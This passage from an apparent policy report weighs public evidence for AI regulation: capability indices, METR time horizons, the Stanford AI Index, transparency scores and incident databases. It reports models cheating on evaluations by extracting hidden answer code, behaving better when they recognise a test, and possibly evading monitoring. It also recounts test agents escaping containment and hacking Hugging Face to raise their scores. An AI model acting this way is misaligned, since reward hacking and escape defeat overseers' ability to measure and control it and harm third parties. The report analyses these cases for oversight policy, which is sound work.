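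In practice, nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI's staff estimate all of them together from the scores. Models that were tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulties. Model A's two scores correspond to x = 4 and x = −2, a difference of 6, so with a slope of 0.2 the hard benchmark must be 30 points harder than the easy one. An old model that scored 12% on the easy benchmark can then be placed at 120 and compared with model C, even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

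The links between models and benchmarks are fairly sparse. Epoch AI reports that an earlier version of the index used 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. That is at most 20% of the possible combinations. To be included, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This rule excludes models tested only on saturated benchmarks, but it could also delay the inclusion of a model that scores above 90% on most existing benchmarks.

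### How the scale is fixed and revised

The scores determine only how far apart models and benchmarks are. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. A value of 160 means only that a model is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

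Each new batch of results requires a new fit, which can change a model's index value even if its own scores have not changed. In an analysis with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026, the values were 153.1 and 153.3, reversing their order. These changes are well within the margin of error, but if a legislature replaced the compute threshold with an index value, the law would have to specify which edition of the index counts.

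### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI has looked for a change of pace in the index three times, using a different design each time.

Epoch AI first examined 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 that had set a new record, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast. Repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

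This analysis did not test whether a smooth curve would fit as well as a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Staff fitted each curve to early data on four measures of capability and checked how well it predicted later results, mainly those of the following six months. On three of the measures, including the ECI, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for "reasoning" models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

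Epoch AI's latest analysis, with data from 1 September 2026, again used two lines. One, based on 13 record-setting models, shows the record rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The other, based on 10 record-setting models, shows a rise of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The three analyses agree that progress sped up in or around 2024 but disagree on the exact date. The first analysis's interval for the date ends before September 2024, possibly because it required the trend lines before and after the change to meet. The latest analysis fits the two lines separately, and they are almost five points apart when the first reasoning models appear. Requiring the lines to meet rules out such a jump, which would tend to place the change too early.

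For the pace premise, the current rate matters more than the date of the change. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a gain of 6 points would raise a model's expected score from 20% to 47%, and a gain of 14 points, which takes about a year at the current rate, would raise it to 83%. A test can go from hard to nearly solved between two of California's yearly reviews. The record rose by 36 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the current rate holds, it will rise by another 56 points in the four years between the EU's broad evaluations. The index does not show whether a particular provision would still work after such a change, but it makes a four-year interval hard to defend.

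The trend line in the latest analysis reaches about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175 for a model that sets a new record at that time. A record above this range would suggest that progress had sped up again.

### Task time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in units that are easier to understand. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the task's length, meaning the time the professionals took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5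 always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown fast enough to make expert forecasts look outdated within weeks. In mid-January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

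METR published its latest edition on 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would almost quadruple in the seven months between California's deadline for public comments and the deadline for its first report on SB 53.

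The index suggests a similar pace. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 4.3 months.

The doubling time is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

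Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR's January 2026 set of 228 tasks included 31 that take a person eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five tasks were that long. The November edition adds longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

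Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Before treating a short burst of doublings as a change of pace, a regulator should check which part of the range it covers.

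The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates similar trends for security risks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. These figures relate more directly to the dangers legislators have in mind than a general index does, but they predate every model released in 2026.

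### Models that the public measures miss

METR does not try to cover every model. In spring 2026, it had no published time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. It published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 about two weeks after the model's release, but took eleven weeks for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI covers far more models, but the last record in its September analysis dates from June.

Neither public series includes models that companies use only internally. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, and according to Globaia, METR used it, with newer unreleased models, to assess how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR estimated a speedup of about a factor of two, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*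 (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If AI is making research faster inside companies, the public series will show the effect only after the companies release the resulting models.

### A test of the compute premise

Because the index uses only test scores, researchers can compare it with training compute without the circularity that affects compute figures inferred from benchmarks. One comparison is especially hard to reconcile with the compute premise. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. This figure combines a confident estimate for the original Kimi K2 with an allowance for later training. xAI's Grok 4, released four months earlier, used more than a hundred times as much compute. Yet in the September data, Kimi K2 Thinking scores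 146.1 and Grok 4 scores 146.9, with overlapping 90% intervals.

Kimi K2 Thinking was less capable than GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6 a week later. This suggests that a fixed threshold can miss models that are as capable as the best models of a few months earlier.

However, Kimi's score may be too high. Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of such models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. METR's tests offer some support for this suspicion. They put Kimi's time horizon at 54 minutes and that of OpenAI's o3 at 91 minutes, although the two are only one point apart on the index. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

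This bias would affect any wider test of the compute premise, because open-weight developers are also more likely to publish training details. The test would overstate the capabilities of models with known compute and make the premise look weaker than it is.

### One number for several abilities

Two models can have the same index value and very different strengths. In an earlier version of the data, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a slightly higher value than OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, 146.2 against 144.1. But on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, Gemini scored 10% and GPT-5 mini scored 20%. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. This is a serious problem for a regulator, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be unusually good at hacking.

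One remedy is to give each model several abilities. In multidimensional item response theory, x becomes a weighted sum of the model's abilities, with different weights for each benchmark, minus the benchmark's difficulty. A mathematics benchmark might depend almost entirely on one ability and a programming benchmark on two. But every extra ability adds an unknown for each model and each benchmark. When most models have not been run on most benchmarks, many combinations of abilities can fit the same scores, and analysts have to add assumptions to choose between them.

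Epoch AI takes the simpler approach of calculating separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index includes tests that are not in the general one, and a model can have a cybersecurity score without a general score. For a law about catastrophic cyberattacks, this index is a better guide than the ECI. Because Epoch AI rescales all three indices to the level of the general index, they show where a model is strong compared with other models, but not whether AI in general is better at mathematics or at hacking.

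### Test scores and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which METR describes as much "cleaner" than real work. The people timed on these tasks also lack an experienced employee's background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when reviewers judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic.

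The November edition included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The acceleration in the ECI may likewise not extend to such tasks. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models to improve.

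This gap matters less for some dangers, such as hacking. An attacker can usually tell immediately whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so hacking resembles the tasks on which models have improved fastest. Benchmarks are probably a better guide to the danger from hacking than to how fast AI will change ordinary jobs.

### Models that cheat or recognise tests

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats attempts that involved cheating.

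| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That conclusion may well be right, but it is weak support for the testing premise, because pre-release testing is most valuable when a model departs from the trend, and METR had to rely partly on the trend.

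METR also observed that the model was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence that awareness of being evaluated made OpenAI models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The researchers therefore could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement seen after their safety training.

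Suppose that 80% of models are safe and that a test exposes 80% of the dangerous ones, with no false alarms. A model that passes is then 95% likely to be safe. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, it exposes only 40% of them, and the figure falls to 87%. If they all do, a pass provides no evidence of safety. In both cases the regulator would see fewer failures and could easily mistake this for an improvement in safety.

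Similarly, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and says it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Who pays for the benchmarks

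Some companies have paid for work behind the index that ranks their models. Google DeepMind funded the paper that describes the underlying method, and some of its researchers worked on the paper. Epoch AI responds that the ECI is an independent product to which it has full rights, and it publishes the code. Developers also report some of the scores themselves and may choose flattering ones. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

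OpenAI funded FrontierMath and received access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose this when it launched the benchmark, but later acknowledged that it should have been more open, and it keeps some problems that OpenAI has not seen. OpenAI also made ten of the 13 models used to calculate the reasoning trend, so any unfair advantage its models had on FrontierMath could affect the estimated pace of progress. The index combines about 40 benchmarks, so one test is unlikely to account for much of that trend, and outside researchers can use the public code to recalculate it without FrontierMath.

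## Yearly compiled statistics: the Stanford AI Index

The AI Index is a yearly report in which Stanford University compiles statistics on AI research, technology, business and policy. Many of the figures come from other organisations, including Epoch AI, so regulators could get some of the data elsewhere. The Index also covers how much developers disclose about their models, which affects every source that relies on developers' reports.

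### Who compiles the Index and where its figures come from

*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) traces the project back to 2017. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published the ninth edition on 13 April 2026. Three of its nine chapters are most relevant to the five premises. "Research and Development" covers training compute and the number of notable models, "Technical Performance" covers benchmark scores, and "Responsible AI" covers safety testing and disclosure. Within these chapters, the incident counts in "Responsible AI" come closest to addressing the control premise. "Research and Development" sorts notable models by country, sector, developer and form of release, but not by compute threshold, so it offers little evidence on the count premise.

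Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* credits Epoch AI for its data on models, and GitHub, LinkedIn, McKinsey and others for its data on software, jobs and business. HAI's staff count scientific papers and patents themselves, run a survey on responsible AI with McKinsey, and check which benchmarks developers report.

The AI Index also estimates the carbon emissions from training. Staff multiply the number of chips by the training time, taking both values from Epoch AI or the developer's technical paper, and enter the result in a published emissions calculator. For newer chips such as Nvidia's H100, they substitute the older A100. The estimate of 72,816 tons of CO2 equivalent for Grok 4 is therefore much less precise than it looks.

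The appendix assumes that the benchmark scores companies report are "accurate and factual", but the co-chairs write in the introduction that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report.

### Evidence on compute and pace

A highlight in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B as achieving results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters. This seems to contradict the compute premise. But in the full report's chart for AIME 2025, a mathematics test, OLMo 3 scores 78.1% and Grok 4 scores 92.7%, so the smaller model got three times as many problems wrong.

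A better counterexample comes from the science chapter, where GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed a model nearly 200 times larger. A compute threshold would probably miss a small specialised model even if it had dangerous abilities. However, the AI Act's compute threshold applies to general-purpose models, so this is evidence of a gap in the rule's scope more than of the threshold failing for the models it covers.

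The evidence against the pace premise is stronger. Lynch reports that AI agents solved 93% of the problems in a cybersecurity test, up from 15% in 2024, which leaves the test nearly saturated. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on real-world tasks, the success rate rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%. Agents still fail roughly one attempt in three, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), but gains as large as these can easily happen between the AI Act's evaluations, which happen every four years.

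### How old the figures are

The age of the data varies widely within one edition. The newest figures, such as the best American model's 2.7% lead over its Chinese rivals in March 2026, were about a month old at publication. Most benchmark scores are from early 2026, and many other statistics cover 2025 or earlier.

| Figure in the 2026 edition | What it describes | Situation in April 2026 | Situation in December 2026 |
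|---|---|---|---|
| 95 notable models released in 2025 | Epoch AI's database on 12 February 2026 | 102 models in the database by 22 April | The count omits every model released in 2026 |
| Top score of 38.3% on Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2026 | Above 50% | Perhaps 67–87% |
| Average transparency score of 40 | Companies' flagship models in May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 | OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra |

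Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by experts in many fields. The trade site Analytics Drift reports both the 38.3% and the higher April scores. The December range is an estimate that starts from 50% in April and assumes the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising by 14 points a year, or about 9 points by December. A 9-point gain would raise a score of 50% to 67% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, and to 87% on one with ARC-AGI's.

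A short delay can reverse a finding, as the count of notable models shows. Stanford HAI reported that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 (95) than in 2024 (98). A later version of the report uses the April data, which has 102 models for 2025. That is a rise from 2024, but the text still describes a fall.

The Index's figures become more out of date until the next edition appears. California's first report on SB 53's definitions is due on 1 January 2027, when the 2026 edition will be more than eight months old. If state officials rely on that edition, they will be judging the law largely on data from 2025.

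### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that AI companies became less transparent in 2025. Its evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate project by researchers at Stanford and other universities. (A foundation model is roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose model.) The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

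*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave each company one point for each of 100 items it adequately disclosed. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the company's flagship model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Two researchers scored each item independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

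Companies could then respond to their scores and disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points. The final score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the process.

| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Items | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public information | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from all 14 companies | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
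| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 40.7 | 95 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) offered a way to judge whether developers become more transparent over time, but it also announced that later editions would adjust the items to keep up with the field. Each adjustment makes the editions harder to compare.

### Why the average fell

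About half of the fall comes from four companies scored for the first time, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. The nine returning companies averaged 49.2, so without the newcomers the average would have fallen by 9 points instead of 17. This comparison is still imperfect because the 2024 average includes five companies missing from the 2025 edition.

The researchers also made many items stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised after the main phase of training. Some changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for only the five largest data sources instead of all.

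Only seven companies submitted reports in 2025, so the researchers had to search for information about the other six. They also gave this task to an AI agent. On average, for each company, the agent found additional information on 13 items but missed information that the researchers had found on eight. Both probably missed some disclosures. This may help explain why Mistral, which submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, fell from 55 points to 18.

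Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, although both submitted reports. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost two to six points, which the stricter items could easily explain.

Some of the decline reflects an actual drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025. Half of the companies that submitted reports in 2024 did not submit one in 2025, a choice that does not depend on how the researchers worded the items.

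The scores are therefore good evidence that disclosure was poor in 2025, but weak evidence of how far it had fallen. Stanford HAI presents the three averages as a single trend without mentioning the changes in companies, items or methods, so a regulator who read only the AI Index would have no reason to doubt the size of the fall.

### Models released without training code

The AI Index's other main finding on disclosure concerns training code, the software used to train a model. In the original version, Stanford HAI reported that developers had released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Four models had open-source code, and the status of the other 11 was unknown.

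The later version gives 81 of 102, which lowers the share without training code from 84% to 79%. The share fell because six of the seven additional models have an unknown status. Among models whose status is known, it is 95% in both versions, so the drop does not mean that developers were more open than the first version suggested.

In the chart, 76 of 119 models were released without training code in 2023 (64%), compared with 80 of 98 in 2024 (82%). Most of the recent increase came in the same year that the average transparency score rose by 21 points. A company can publish more about its usage policies while keeping its code secret, so "transparency" is too broad a term for a regulator who needs a particular fact, such as a model's training compute.

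### How missing disclosures distort other indicators

The transparency index adds to the evidence that compute figures are missing mainly for the largest models. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine compute items. According to Epoch AI's estimates, the developers that disclosed the least about compute also made the models that probably used the most. In 2024, by contrast, AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, only 6% of the EU threshold.

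Missing data can also create a false trend. The reported parameter counts of notable models have stayed near one trillion for three years. Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates their growth, because companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published parameter counts for several of their largest recent models. If a company moved from a one-trillion-parameter model to one five times larger and kept the size secret, the chart would stay flat. A legislator could mistake the flat line for a slowdown and conclude that the premise about pace still held.

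Safety results are even more vulnerable to selective reporting. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help to sell a model, while reporting its risks could invite lawsuits. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests of their model, but only four published results from pre-release risk tests when they released it.

Stanford HAI found a similar gap when it checked which benchmark results developers had reported for seven leading models. The developers had published 36 of 63 possible results on capability benchmarks, but only 5 of 63 on benchmarks for safety and other aspects of responsible AI. Companies also run internal safety tests but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

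Suppose ten developers each test one model for a dangerous ability and three find it. If all ten publish, the public learns that 30% of the models have the ability. If the three keep their results secret, the public record shows seven tests and no dangerous models.

Published scores can also overstate how well a model does on new problems. If the test questions were in its training data, the model may reproduce memorized answers. No company in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

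Missing assessments also make the testing premise harder to disprove, because outside researchers cannot refute an assessment that a developer never published.

Independent benchmark tests and satellite images of data centres avoid this weakness because they do not depend on developers' reports. Legal duties could also help. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which Wan and colleagues expect to improve disclosure. But they note that the Act requires little other disclosure to the public. A company could therefore give its compute figures to the AI Office without those figures ever appearing in a public dataset.

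### What a yearly compendium is good for

The AI Index's main strengths are its long time series and its wide range of subjects. Its counts of notable models go back to 2003, and a legislator can find figures on investment, employment, public opinion and new laws in the same report. The appendix explains many of the methods, and HAI publishes the data behind the charts. The dated editions also show what people knew at the time, whereas a live database may show only the latest values.

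Some of the Index's series are less continuous than they look. On one test of factual accuracy, the top models had error rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in the 2025 edition and 1.8% to 5.4% in the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI explains that the new results cover a different set of models, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that models became less accurate. The count of notable models has a similar problem, because Epoch AI has changed its definition of "notable".

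HAI also corrects figures after publication. The first version of the 2026 edition stated that the water used to run GPT-4o for a year might exceed the drinking water needs of 12 million people, which HAI later changed to 1.2 million. Anyone who cites the Index should note which version they used and, for an important decision, check the original source. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, a reference page about the report, warns that the Index's business adoption figures typically come from McKinsey's survey, although readers may take them for Stanford's own.

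The same page lists Google and OpenAI among the funders of the 2026 edition. The steering committee includes people from Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs, all of which the transparency index scores. Stanford HAI describes the AI Index as an independent, neutral alternative to data from organisations with a stake in AI's success. Nothing in the 2026 edition suggests that funders changed its findings, and the chapter on responsible AI criticises several of these companies. The conflict of interest matters most for the benchmark scores, because HAI accepts the companies' own results as accurate.

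## Records of AI incidents

Unlike compute estimates and benchmark scores, which describe models, incident records describe what happened when somebody ran one, so they are the most direct public evidence on the control premise. The two main collections are the AI Incident Database, which human editors maintain, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD monitor gathers cases from the news automatically. Neither collection's totals are much use for testing the premise, but a single well-documented case can be decisive.

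### How an event enters the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, accepts reports from anyone. This fits what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls citizen reporting, in which members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report incidents.

An editor then decides whether the report describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask:

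- Did a specific event take place?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help to cause the event, so that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it?
- Did anyone suffer harm, or come close to it?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The threshold for harm is low enough that a court filing later corrected or an unjustified account suspension can qualify. Editors record allegations without investigating whether each one is true.

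Near harm counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A dangerously moving robot qualifies if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if it detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors also normally exclude errors that stay inside testing. These rules make sense for an archive of harm, but they leave out much of what a regulator would want to know about the control premise. The editors would probably not list a model's escape from its test environment if the developer's safeguards stopped it before it affected anyone, although a series of such escapes would be a valuable early warning.

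To avoid duplicates, editors of the AI Incident Database file every article, lawsuit and official finding about the same event under one incident number. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a collection of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. If the same system later causes similar harm in a similar way, editors can list the new event as a "variant" of the first, or give it its own number if the actors or the setting matter. The number of incidents therefore depends partly on editorial judgement.

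The guide sets no deadline for adding an event. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that manual review produces better records but slows additions. Editors record the date each incident happened, if they can establish it, so late additions change the totals for past years.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's system is much faster. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models from OpenAI discard irrelevant events and sort the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly have led to it. If the articles about an event suggest different labels, the event gets the most common one. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether to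 merge them.

The OECD's incident monitor runs every day on events that are one to four days old, so the lag is short for anything the press covers promptly. But the OECD warns that articles published after that window are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event, so a story that develops over months may be counted several times. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and began relabelling older cases. Until it finishes, a trend that crosses that date may partly reflect the new method.

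The AI Incident Database recorded about 30 incidents a month in 2025. The OECD's monitor averaged 326 a month in the six months to January 2026, with a peak of 435, according to Stanford HAI.

### Why the rise in incidents is not a rate of harm

Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. This does not show that AI became 55% more dangerous to use, because nobody has a reliable figure for how much people used it. Incidents per use fell by 22% if use doubled between the two years, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%.

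Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. AI lacks a comparable measure of use. A passenger mile is a fairly uniform unit, but one "use" of AI could be a question to a chatbot or a week of unsupervised programming, so even a complete log of AI use would be hard to turn into the denominator of an incident rate.

The share of incidents that reaches the database can also change. Suppose 4,660 incidents happened each year and editors learned of 5% of them in 2024 and about 7.8% in 2025. The database would show 233 incidents and then 362, although only the reporting had changed. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that press attention does shift. It sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention relative to others, some come and go, and some decline. Atherton and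 McGregor add that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting are probably overrepresented, while harm inside private organisations may be underrepresented. They advise against treating counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

A survey avoids part of this problem because it has a known number of respondents. In a Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at the affected organisations, but they may also have used AI more or looked harder for failures.

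Most of the premises also concern only a small share of the incidents in the databases. Two of the three examples that Stanford HAI chose for 2025 were frauds, one using deepfake videos of a Chinese actor and the other using fake shop websites. Both did damage, but they aren't evidence about whether developers can contain their systems. The compute premise is no easier to test, because the databases' core fields do not include training compute. Editors record the developer and the system when a source identifies them, but a researcher would have to look up each named model's training compute in a database such as Epoch AI's.

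### What a single case can refute

A single confirmed exception disproves a claim that something always holds. If developers always contain the systems they run, a confirmed escape has a 0% chance of occurring, whereas the indicator in the earlier example tripped 10% of the time even when the premise was true. A confirmed escape therefore lowers the regulator's confidence in the claim to zero, whether it started at 80% or 99%. As with any tripped indicator, this result holds even if the records miss many other incidents, provided that the record of the escape is accurate.

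A defender of the premise can make a weaker claim, such as that developers contain their systems in nearly every test. One escape cannot refute that claim, and no public source counts the tests, so the escape rate can't be calculated. But the regulator then has to ask whether the rule still works if only the weaker claim is true. If one test in 10,000 ends in an escape, a company that runs 10,000 tests a year should expect about one escape annually. That might be tolerable for a model that writes poor code, but not for one that can attack a power grid.

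### The breach of Hugging Face's systems

Two models escaped from OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. One was the public GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability by running them as agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own. The agents took material from Hugging Face that helped them score higher on the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

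Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, KQED reports. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had already gone to the police, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. It published a technical report on 26 August, the same day two outside research groups published theirs, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

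The record is unusually strong because the victim and the company responsible, OpenAI, both confirmed the breach, and OpenAI had good reason to play it down. It also shows how much incident records depend on who discloses information. Between 16 and 21 July, an editor could have recorded only a cyberattack by an unknown party using AI, which would have been evidence of misuse but had no bearing on the control premise. The event became a counterexample to that premise once OpenAI admitted its role.

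The breach is evidence against relying on monitoring as well as containment. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. As at Bhopal, people inside the company had recorded the warning signs, but nobody acted on them in time. An OpenAI employee also told Booth that the company did not by default monitor the system on which it evaluated models.

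The breach is weak evidence about products with their safeguards on, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It is still relevant to the control premise, which also covers internal tests. A developer most needs containment to hold when testing a model's hacking ability.

Another objection is that OpenAI was careless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told Booth that the company had not truly sealed off the test environment, and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. On this view, developers can contain their models, but OpenAI failed to. That may be right for current models, but it does not justify a law that lets developers design their own precautions, because such a law depends on what they actually do. Even good practice may not be enough for future models. The UN Scientific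 Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) warns that halting this incident does not guarantee control of more capable models.

In the weeks after the OpenAI breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Sabin reports. Because three companies have admitted such incidents, the breach is hard to dismiss as one firm's bad luck. But the admissions do not show that escapes became more common that summer, since the publicity gave every developer a reason to search its own records.

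### Legal duties to report incidents

Mandatory reporting could reduce dependence on press coverage and voluntary admissions. The EU, California and New York have each passed laws requiring incident reports, but the public will see far less of these reports than of the two voluntary collections.

| Record | Who reports | What qualifies | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
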